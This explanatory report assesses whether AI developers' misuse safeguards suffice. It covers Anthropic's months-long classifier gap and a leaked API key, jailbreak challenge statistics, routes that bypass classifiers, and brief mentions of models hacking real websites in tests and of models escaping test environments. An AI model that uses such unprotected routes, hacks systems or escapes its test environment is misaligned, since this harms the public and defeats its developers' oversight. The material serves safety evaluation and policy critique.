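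The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 34 cases among the 378. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so an attacker hired as one would have had an excuse for every flag. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got that job.

Even a perfect search could not have shown that the safeguards met their requirement, because the classifiers on these platforms did not prevent any misuse, whether or not anyone attempted it. If the search was right, Anthropic avoided harm because its contractors did not ask for harmful help.

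Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. It also believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another failure described in the August report supports this. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

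The feedback platforms also had a second security failure. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, so nearly all of the exposure came before the company knew.

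### Why good test results did not help

Testers spent thousands of hours red teaming Anthropic's classifiers. Their results may have been accurate for the products they attacked, but do not cover routes where the classifiers are not running. thezvi suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have often used such a route rather than found a jailbreak.

A hypothetical example shows how much a small unprotected route can matter. Suppose a developer's classifiers block 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but 1% of all dangerous requests arrive by a route without classifiers. About 2% get through in total, half of them by the unprotected route. If the developer makes the classifiers ten times better, so that they miss only 0.1%, about 1.1% still get through. Using the original classifiers on every route would work slightly better, letting through 1%. The difference is greater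 against an attacker who knows about the unprotected route and can send every request through it.

A developer therefore needs evidence that its safeguards are running, as well as evidence that they work. It can choose a harmless marker request that the classifiers always block, send it through every route each day, and check that it is blocked and logged. It can also compare the routes listed in its safety case with those its servers handle. The developer should investigate if a platform with many red-teamers never produces a flag.

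Exemptions need the same checks, because some are deliberate. In its safeguards plan of May 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from blocking classifiers. A developer that grants exemptions should record who has them, why, and when they expire, so that an exemption meant for one group cannot cover 50,000 other people unnoticed.

### Biological research on Anthropic's models

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which working scientists had used its models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines.

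The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, and Anthropic investigated further because of the content and a link to a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had also arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic later found that the research had continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

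In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked this work, so all of it took place on two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave only limited help. The safeguards reduced the uplift but did not stop the project.

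The classifiers did not stop the other three projects either. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The two remaining researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely unimpeded. Anthropic explains that its classifiers are designed to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts studying new molecules.

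In most of the five cases, the researchers got substantial work done before Anthropic banned them, though ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes the disclosure as a success in blocking misuse. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, also finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity. He argues in the nonprofit's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The cases show that Anthropic can find suspicious research among a huge number of conversations, but the disruption did not last in the first case, and the cases cannot show what share of such research Anthropic finds.

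Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Results like these give a developer whose requirement mentions only lone novices a reason to write another requirement. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses of such advanced biology, and that developers should offer help with it only to verified users.

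### What a reassessment plan must contain

The reassessment plan must specify when the developer will check the sufficiency argument, which events will prompt an extra check, who is responsible and how quickly they must act. It must also give someone the power to restrict access and state which results would mean that the conclusion no longer holds.

A plan for the chat model might include the following entries. The deadlines are invented, and each developer would have to work out its own:

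| When | Who is responsible | Deadline | First action | The conclusion no longer holds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | Head of safeguard testing | Two weeks | Repeat the red-team tests and recalculate the risk | The safeguards add less than 37 days to a novice's work |
| A marker request gets through or leaves no log entry | Engineer on duty | One hour | Close the route | The route was open to users without working safeguards |
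| Someone reports a universal jailbreak | Incident manager | One day to confirm, three days to fix | Send biology requests to a weaker model | The jailbreak still works after three days |
| The developer adds a route or exemption, or loosens a filter | Manager of that product | Before the change | Test the safeguards in the new configuration | No evidence covers the new configuration |
| Usage records reveal a type of attacker outside the requirement | Head of threat investigations | One week | Restrict similar accounts | The model could give such attackers material help |

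The 37-day figure comes from the invented risk estimate. The work takes a novice 20 days without safeguards, and the estimated risk exceeds the developer's threshold unless safeguards raise that to at least about 57 days. Calculating this figure before release makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that a bad result is acceptable.

A schedule alone is not enough, because staff who follow it may keep checking the same things. When Anthropic published its February report, the classifier gap was nine months old, and Anthropic had missed it because nobody had put the feedback platforms on the list of things to check. Events at other companies should also prompt a check. thezvi notes that Anthropic learned of three cases in which its models had hacked real websites during tests, but only after events at OpenAI led it to review old records.

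Deadlines should cover the time needed to detect a problem as well as the time needed to fix it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month, but that month starts when a test reveals the danger. If a safeguard is off for eleven months before the developer notices, users have had eleven months without it, even if the fix takes an hour. The daily marker request in the table limits the time to detect such a failure to about a day.

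The person responsible must be able to close a route without asking the people who earn money from it. They should also have milder options than taking the whole model offline, such as switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic does for risky biology requests. Restricting access cannot undo help that the model has already given. When Anthropic banned a developer who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, the finished platform kept running on other models.

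When a result contradicts the sufficiency argument, the developer should immediately withdraw the conclusion for the affected route, even if it has found no misuse. It can restore the conclusion after fixing the problem and testing the fix. This would have been the right response to the classifier gap, regardless of what the search of the old transcripts found.

### Anthropic's commitments in 2026

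Anthropic's published commitments include some of these elements. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, describes a schedule of Risk Reports every three to six months. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that all developers of advanced AI publish such a report at least every six months, and publish a description of each new model's safety when they release it or add a major capability.

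Anthropic has also committed to publishing updates between reports under two conditions. If it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it will publish a discussion of how the new model affects the analysis. It will do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally falls within the policy's scope. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Mythos met the first condition and that the company deployed it without publishing the required discussion. Such disputes are harder to settle when the condition depends on the developer's own judgement than when it is a fixed score on a named test.

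Both triggers require Anthropic to publish something, but neither requires it to restrict access. In a policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic promises that classifiers "will be regularly updated" with data from monitoring, incidents, bug bounties and red teaming. These are the right sources, but "regularly" could mean every day or every year.

After the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic made some changes that address the kind of mistake behind the classifier gap. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of AI agents used by the company's staff and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices.

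The commitments are weakest in specifying which results would force the company to change its conclusion. thezvi wants developers to commit in advance to specific responses to specific events, and expects them to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a commitment is weak if the developer can rewrite the test after seeing the results.

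The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether other developers have had fewer gaps, found fewer or kept them private.

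## How developers have argued that their safeguards suffice

Some developers have published the arguments behind their releases. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a full argument, with redactions, that the safeguards were sufficient for the company's first models with biological classifiers. OpenAI publishes its rules for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient in one document and its evidence about each model in others.

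### The requirement in Anthropic's 2025 report

AI Safety Level 3 is a set of protections in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy required them for any model that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections had to "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic divided this into two tasks: identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and creating significant obstacles to each.

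Neither task has a numerical threshold. Anthropic argued that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It therefore relies on the word "significant" where Clymer and colleagues' example uses a risk threshold. Anthropic also rejected two stricter readings of its policy. One would have required it to block every route to harm, however unlikely, and the other to make its safeguards 100% effective. It thought the burden of such measures would be out of proportion to their benefit.

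Anthropic set a modest target because, when it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for an AI model. The company set out to end that. Its standard was strict in one respect, because it measured added harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023, so a rival's later model could not make Anthropic's own contribution look smaller.

Anthropic focused on non-expert attackers who need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Its main analysis provisionally excludes anyone who needs only brief help. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a good plan in a short time and then carry it out without AI, but judged long-term guidance far more useful. It also claimed less protection against types of weapon it had not concentrated on. Its definition of an attacker excludes people with advanced training, and such people were later found to have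 conducted the biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

### The safeguards and the evidence for them

Anthropic's refusal training and its classifiers on requests and answers are meant to stop its models from giving dangerous help. Its other measures are mostly for finding and fixing jailbreaks that get past these safeguards. Slower, more powerful classifiers search the records for signs of jailbreaks, and outside firms watch forums and black markets. A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The top payment comes to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a top-quality one. Anthropic can often fix a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but a new kind of defence could take months.

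The evidence about human attackers comes from the public challenge of February 2025, in which four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, nobody got the eighth in less than three hours. The participants also had an automatic grader that showed how close they were, which a real attacker would not have.

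These results are good evidence about the system people attacked, but Anthropic released a different one. The challenge used an earlier classifier and questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers on the released product were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust.

Anthropic also compared the classifiers it planned to release with an older system, in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of red teaming. On a fixed set of successful attacks from bug-bounty testing, the older system blocked 93.1% and the new one 98.3%. This makes it less likely that the new, smaller classifiers were weaker overall, but the older system was not the one in the public challenge. The comparison also cannot show how the new classifiers would handle attacks designed for them, which is what the 33 hours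 measured.

In another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, making about 10,000 prompts. The system blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. If each question appeared in 400 versions, one per technique, a single technique that worked on all 25 questions would account for 25 of those 30. The result is compatible with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic would have to publish the results for each technique to rule that out.

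Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In the challenge, answers from jailbroken models contained about 69% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards. But Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. On six of the eight questions their average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark, so these figures mostly measure when participants stopped trying. On one question the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected model's (4.8 against 4.4), although Anthropic describes the unprotected scores as "consistently much higher".

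Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. The trial directly measured how much the model helped people, which most red-team tests do not. However, groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much.

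The last piece of evidence is about how quickly safeguards can be updated. Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-team prompts into an earlier and a later half, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. False alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. All the prompts came from the same red-teaming programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from outside the programme would.

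### From the evidence to "qualify"

Anthropic examined seven ways an attacker might get sustained help and concluded from this that its safeguards meet the standard. The table groups the seven by the evidence behind them and adds three matters they do not cover.

| Threat or period | Safeguards relied on | Published evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known universal jailbreak | Classifiers, bounty, rapid fixes | Human and automated tests, small trial, test of rapid fixes | Human figures come from an older system and chemical questions |
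| Private jailbreak, found or bought | Bounty, monitoring of black markets | Reasoning only | No figure for how many private jailbreaks Anthropic detects |
| Abuse of a trusted user's exemption | Vetting, monitoring for leaked keys | Description of the process | No test of the vetting |
| Stolen model, used privately or shared | Separate security standard | Reference to that standard | Depends on another argument |
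| Harmless-looking questions | Classifiers | Design aim | No direct test |
| Brief help | Classifiers | Same tests as for public jailbreaks | Left out of the main analysis |
| Partners' platforms | Not published | Internal document | Nothing for outsiders to check |
| After release | Reviews, monitoring | A plan | No result that would count as failure |

Most of the evidence is about the threat in the top row. Anthropic considered this threat the most important, so it was right to test it most, but it calls the threats in several other rows "unlikely" without any measurements to support that. The row on harmless-looking questions shows how hard such a judgement is to check. Anthropic blocked 64.6% of one public set of biology questions and 72.3% of another. It did not expect to block them all, because both sets leave out the most dangerous topics. Neither figure measures how much an attacker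 could learn from the questions that got through.

Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". The published version does not explain how the company arrived at this figure. It would be right if, for example, a new jailbreak appeared every 50 days and took five to ten days to fix.

Even if the prediction is correct, the risk depends on how the days of access are spread over the year. One day in five is 73 days a year. If those days are scattered, a novice who needs advice at every stage will keep losing access, but a project of "weeks to months" could fit within a single ten-week stretch. A novice who can collect all the answers in advance needs access on only one day.

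Anthropic added that it would treat any period when the classifiers were down as worse than one with a universal jailbreak, and that it expected such outages to be rare. The eleven months in which its feedback platforms ran without classifiers began in the same month.

The argument is weakest on what evidence would overturn it. Anthropic's policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. The report lists things to monitor, including black-market prices for jailbreaks and differences between products, but gives no values for them. The company promised to review the whole argument at least once a year. If something changed enough to weaken it, an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, are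 examples "rather than commitments".

### Anthropic's argument in 2026

Anthropic's later Risk Reports kept much of this reasoning. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic again considered how available universal jailbreaks were and how quickly it could fix them, before discussing other threat variants. It also covered novel weapons in a separate chapter. In the August edition, which covers events up to mid-July, Anthropic estimates both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist, an approach thezvi approves of.

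In 2025 Anthropic argued that its safeguards met a standard, but in 2026 it instead rated the remaining risk. A risk rating depends not only on the safeguards but also on what the model can do and how many people would misuse it. The rating can stay low even when a safeguard fails completely, as long as nobody exploits the failure, which is how Anthropic judged the case of the missing classifiers. A developer that publishes a rating should therefore also report whether each safeguard met its own requirement.

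### OpenAI's decision procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes who decides whether safeguards suffice and what they must consider. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide, in making known biological or chemical weapons. It reaches "Critical" if it can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

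Staff first list the plausible ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one they choose safeguards, a way of measuring how well each safeguard works, and a level it has to reach. The resulting Safeguards Report must also assess the remaining risk and state any notable limitations. It can rely on three kinds of claim about malicious users:

- they cannot get the dangerous help
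- monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm
- the people with access will not misuse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then decides whether it is confident in the safeguards, needs more tests or wants stronger measures. It advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision with oversight from a committee of the board.

This procedure is more explicit than the one in Anthropic's 2025 report, especially in calling for a pass mark for each safeguard. But OpenAI sets the pass marks for each deployment, and the framework does not say how high they must be. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces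 the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition limits how far one company can weaken its safeguards, though two companies that each stay slightly more protective than the other's previous level could still both weaken theirs.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this followed signs that its model Astra was close to the Critical level in cyber security, and that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI also paused a large planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’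 Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. In September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and described the safeguards for releasing it in *Path to Astra*.

The threshold did affect OpenAI's actions, but the company had to write the standard for Critical safeguards when it already had a model that needed them. In 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A standard written earlier would have been easier to trust, because nobody would have known which model it had to allow.

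### OpenAI's evidence in 2026

The published evidence for Astra includes its results on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, where it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell by a factor of nearly five, not counting any that classifiers might also block. OpenAI also retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks.

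In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests on the next models, which reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. It classed both models as Critical in cyber security and High in biology and chemistry.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra found a weakness that a test of the whole product would have missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions with different safeguards, using requests for help getting around the checks on DNA orders. With all its safeguards on, the system refused every request. With the biological classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier models had refused 100% under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied a version that refused every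 request even with the classifiers off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

A Safeguards Report that relied on the product's score would have shown 100% both before and after the fix. Yet the first version depended almost entirely on its classifiers for these requests, and an attacker might get past the classifiers or steal access from a trusted user who has them switched off. The case shows that a sufficiency argument can lead to changes in a product when someone tests its parts before the decision. A perfect score on this benchmark is still narrow evidence, because the updated version may have learned to refuse that type of request specifically.

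The day after the release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to deployment. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that it had delayed several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to bring them up to its safety standards. It added that demanding stronger evidence slows releases. The delays are useful evidence that the reviews can stop a product, but much of the account is about preventing models from escaping their test environments, which does not bear on misuse by customers.

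### Comparing three developers

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind prepares safeguards and a "safety case" together when a model reaches a "critical capability level". It tests the safeguards through methods such as red teaming and threat modelling. It offers the model to the general public only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate.

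| | Anthropic (2025 report) | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for safeguards | Significant obstacles on the likeliest routes | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Adequate safety case |
| Kinds of evidence | Red teaming, automated tests, small trial, speed of fixes | Measured performance of each safeguard, remaining risk, rivals' models | Red teaming, threat modelling |
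| Who decides | Responsible Scaling Officer handles reassessment | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Corporate governance body |
| What would change the decision | A change that materially weakens the argument | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working | New red-team results or threat models |

Each standard depends on how the company interprets the word "significant", "sufficiently" or "adequate", and the same company wants to sell the model. The standard in the bottom row is the vaguest. An outsider who learned of a new universal jailbreak could not use any of these documents to predict whether the developer would restrict access.

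### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

This vagueness is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

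*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into three criteria for whether safeguards are sufficient. First, a developer should state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Second, it should pair each danger sign in a model with a measurable level of protection that the safeguards have to reach. Third, it should use a risk model to justify why reaching that level keeps the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 report states no maximum risk, so it could not meet the third criterion, however good its red-team results were. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

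Aviation and nuclear power are demanding comparisons. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also accept that those industries learned gradually from accidents, which AI developers may not be able to do safely. Campos co-wrote both the criteria and the study that applies them, so the study is not an independent check on the choice of criteria.

To see what is possible now, Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

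| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The scoring standard seems fairest for governance. Companies can appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors without new science, and some already do, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The standard is harshest on risk analysis, where even combining the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 39%. Low scores there may be partly because nobody has developed the necessary methods yet.

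The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that its safeguards are 34% sufficient, or that they are better than those of a company that scored 20%.

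Several of these documents have changed since the 2025 scores. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025 and a revised safety policy from February 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework and has added a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. The 2025 scores don't show whether these versions are stronger. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports would probably help on transparency, but its new threshold for novel weapons is harder for a model to reach. OpenAI's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a new assessment would have to determine which definition applies to a given decision.

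Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change corrects an error or weakens a commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a change log, so readers can tell that the company deliberately moved persuasion out of the framework.

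### Judgement or fixed proof

Developers defend their reliance on judgement mainly by pointing to missing data. No statistics exist on AI-assisted biological attacks, and Anthropic did not want to invent a precise figure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, so arguments about AI cannot easily be as rigorous as those about aircraft or reactors. It regards full safety cases as a goal to work towards. A fixed test could also become inadequate. If a company had promised in 2023 to release any model that refused 99% of plain dangerous requests, it could have kept its promise by releasing a model that was vulnerable to every public jailbreak.

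Critics reply that a company has a risk limit even if it doesn't state one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders struggle to examine an unstated limit or notice when it changes. They also object to phrases such as "may consider" in commitments to pause development, because a company can keep such a commitment by doing nothing.

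Expert judgement can also rest on a shared mistake. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments create a false sense of security if they are based on the assumption that novices lack the practical skill to make weapons. They describe a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. By contrast, the experts in Parry and colleagues' study greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Because experts can be wrong in either direction, a company cannot make their judgement reliable simply by choosing cautious ones.

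Outsiders also struggle to check a judgement from the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a different chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

The critics' case is strongest where a developer has already made a judgement that it could test. Nobody can measure how many people will try to build a biological weapon next year, but Anthropic could count the days on which a public universal jailbreak works against its models. It could publish the count every quarter and commit to restricting access if such a jailbreak worked on more than one day in five, the upper end of its prediction. OpenAI could set the pass marks in its Safeguards Reports before it sees the test results and publish any that a release fails to meet.

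## Adversarial review of the argument

In adversarial review, reviewers look for flaws in the argument that the safeguards are sufficient. They may do this without prompting the model, unlike a red team, which tries to get past the safeguards.

Suppose the chat model's red team reports that no tester got dangerous help within ten weeks. A reviewer could accept this and still ask whether the testers worked as hard as a determined novice would, or whether the business interface uses the same filters as the website. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, were off on its feedback platforms. No attack on the classifiers could have revealed this, but a reviewer who asked for proof that they were running on every route to the model might have found out.

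The Frontier Model Forum treats reviewing the safety argument and testing the safeguards as separate kinds of third-party assessment. In the first, which it calls a holistic review, experts trace the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Common flaws include treating a lack of evidence as proof that there is no danger, dismissing unfavourable results, and assuming that attackers will overlook simple techniques. The Forum also points out that documents describe how the developer intends the safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice, and that reviewers who run no tests are unlikely to discover a new attack. A developer therefore needs both kinds of assessment.

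### Why authors tend to confirm their own case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the official inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

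*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped write the case, and very few of them knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

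Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Their authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies". Auditors mostly checked whether the authors had followed the process. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases" and having the people who operate the equipment help write them. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly.

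Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the more general criticism that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this bias among the problems Leveson sees in safety cases, and notes that these problems echo Haddon-Cave's. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes how staff at an AI company who expect a model to be harmless might test its hacking skills on tasks that are unlikely to bring out the dangerous ones. They could do this without intending to mislead anyone.

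Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to regulate oil platforms in the North Sea, disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He finds no source for the claim and argues that the published North Sea data do not support it. He also objects that Leveson relies heavily on Nimrod, which was an unusually bad case.

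However, Wilkinson accepts the point about confirmation bias and replies that this is why British and Australian regulators rigorously challenge the safety cases they receive. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, also consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They reject some other objections, such as the complaint that engineers write safety cases only after finishing a system's design.

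It is unclear how strong the bias is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without it. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, objects that someone would first have to show that the bias affects people assessing a safety case. But a developer doesn't need to settle this before appointing a critic, because a critic can also find ordinary mistakes. Wilkinson's remedy depends on a regulator with the power to reject a case, so a developer that approves its own case has to arrange for someone to argue against it.

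### How reviewers record and answer doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method that makes the search for doubts part of writing the case. It begins by making each inference deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true. Suppose the developer argues that the chat model is safe because its website and its business interface are safe. This follows only if there are no other ways to access the model, so the developer has to add that claim and support it.

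Next, the reviewers weigh the evidence. A favourable result is worth little if the developer would probably have seen it even if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby mention several ways to measure this, including

> (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

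For example, suppose the chat model refuses 99% of plain dangerous requests. A reviewer might expect this with 95% probability if the safeguards are adequate and 90% if they are not, because even weak safeguards usually block plain requests. The score is only 0.03. If skilled testers fail to bypass the safeguards for ten weeks, the probabilities might be 80% and 10%, which gives a score of 0.78. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer labels such as "low" and "high" to invented numbers. Either way, the comparison stops a developer from counting a result as strong evidence just because adequate safeguards would produce it.

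The reviewers then look for defeaters, which come in two main kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not adequately support the claim. For instance, the red team may have tested an older classifier than the one the developer plans to release. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which someone gets dangerous help in two days when the developer claims it takes ten weeks.

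The developer can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, improving the safeguards, or changing the safety case. If the red team tested the older product's classifier instead of the new one's, the developer could repeat the test on the new classifier or show that both classifiers block the same attacks. It could also limit its claim to the older product, but then it would have no argument for releasing the new one.

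Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a counter-case, in which a separate team argues that the main claim is false. The team can start from the original document, because each claim in it is a possible target. For the chat model, the team might argue that a novice can get dangerous help within a week, because a banned user needs only two days to open a new account and a published jailbreak keeps working until the developer next retrains the classifiers. One strong defeater is enough for the counter-case to succeed, because the original case needs all its essential claims to hold. A team that works entirely independently may also raise doubts that are irrelevant to the original argument, so somebody has to pick out the relevant ones.

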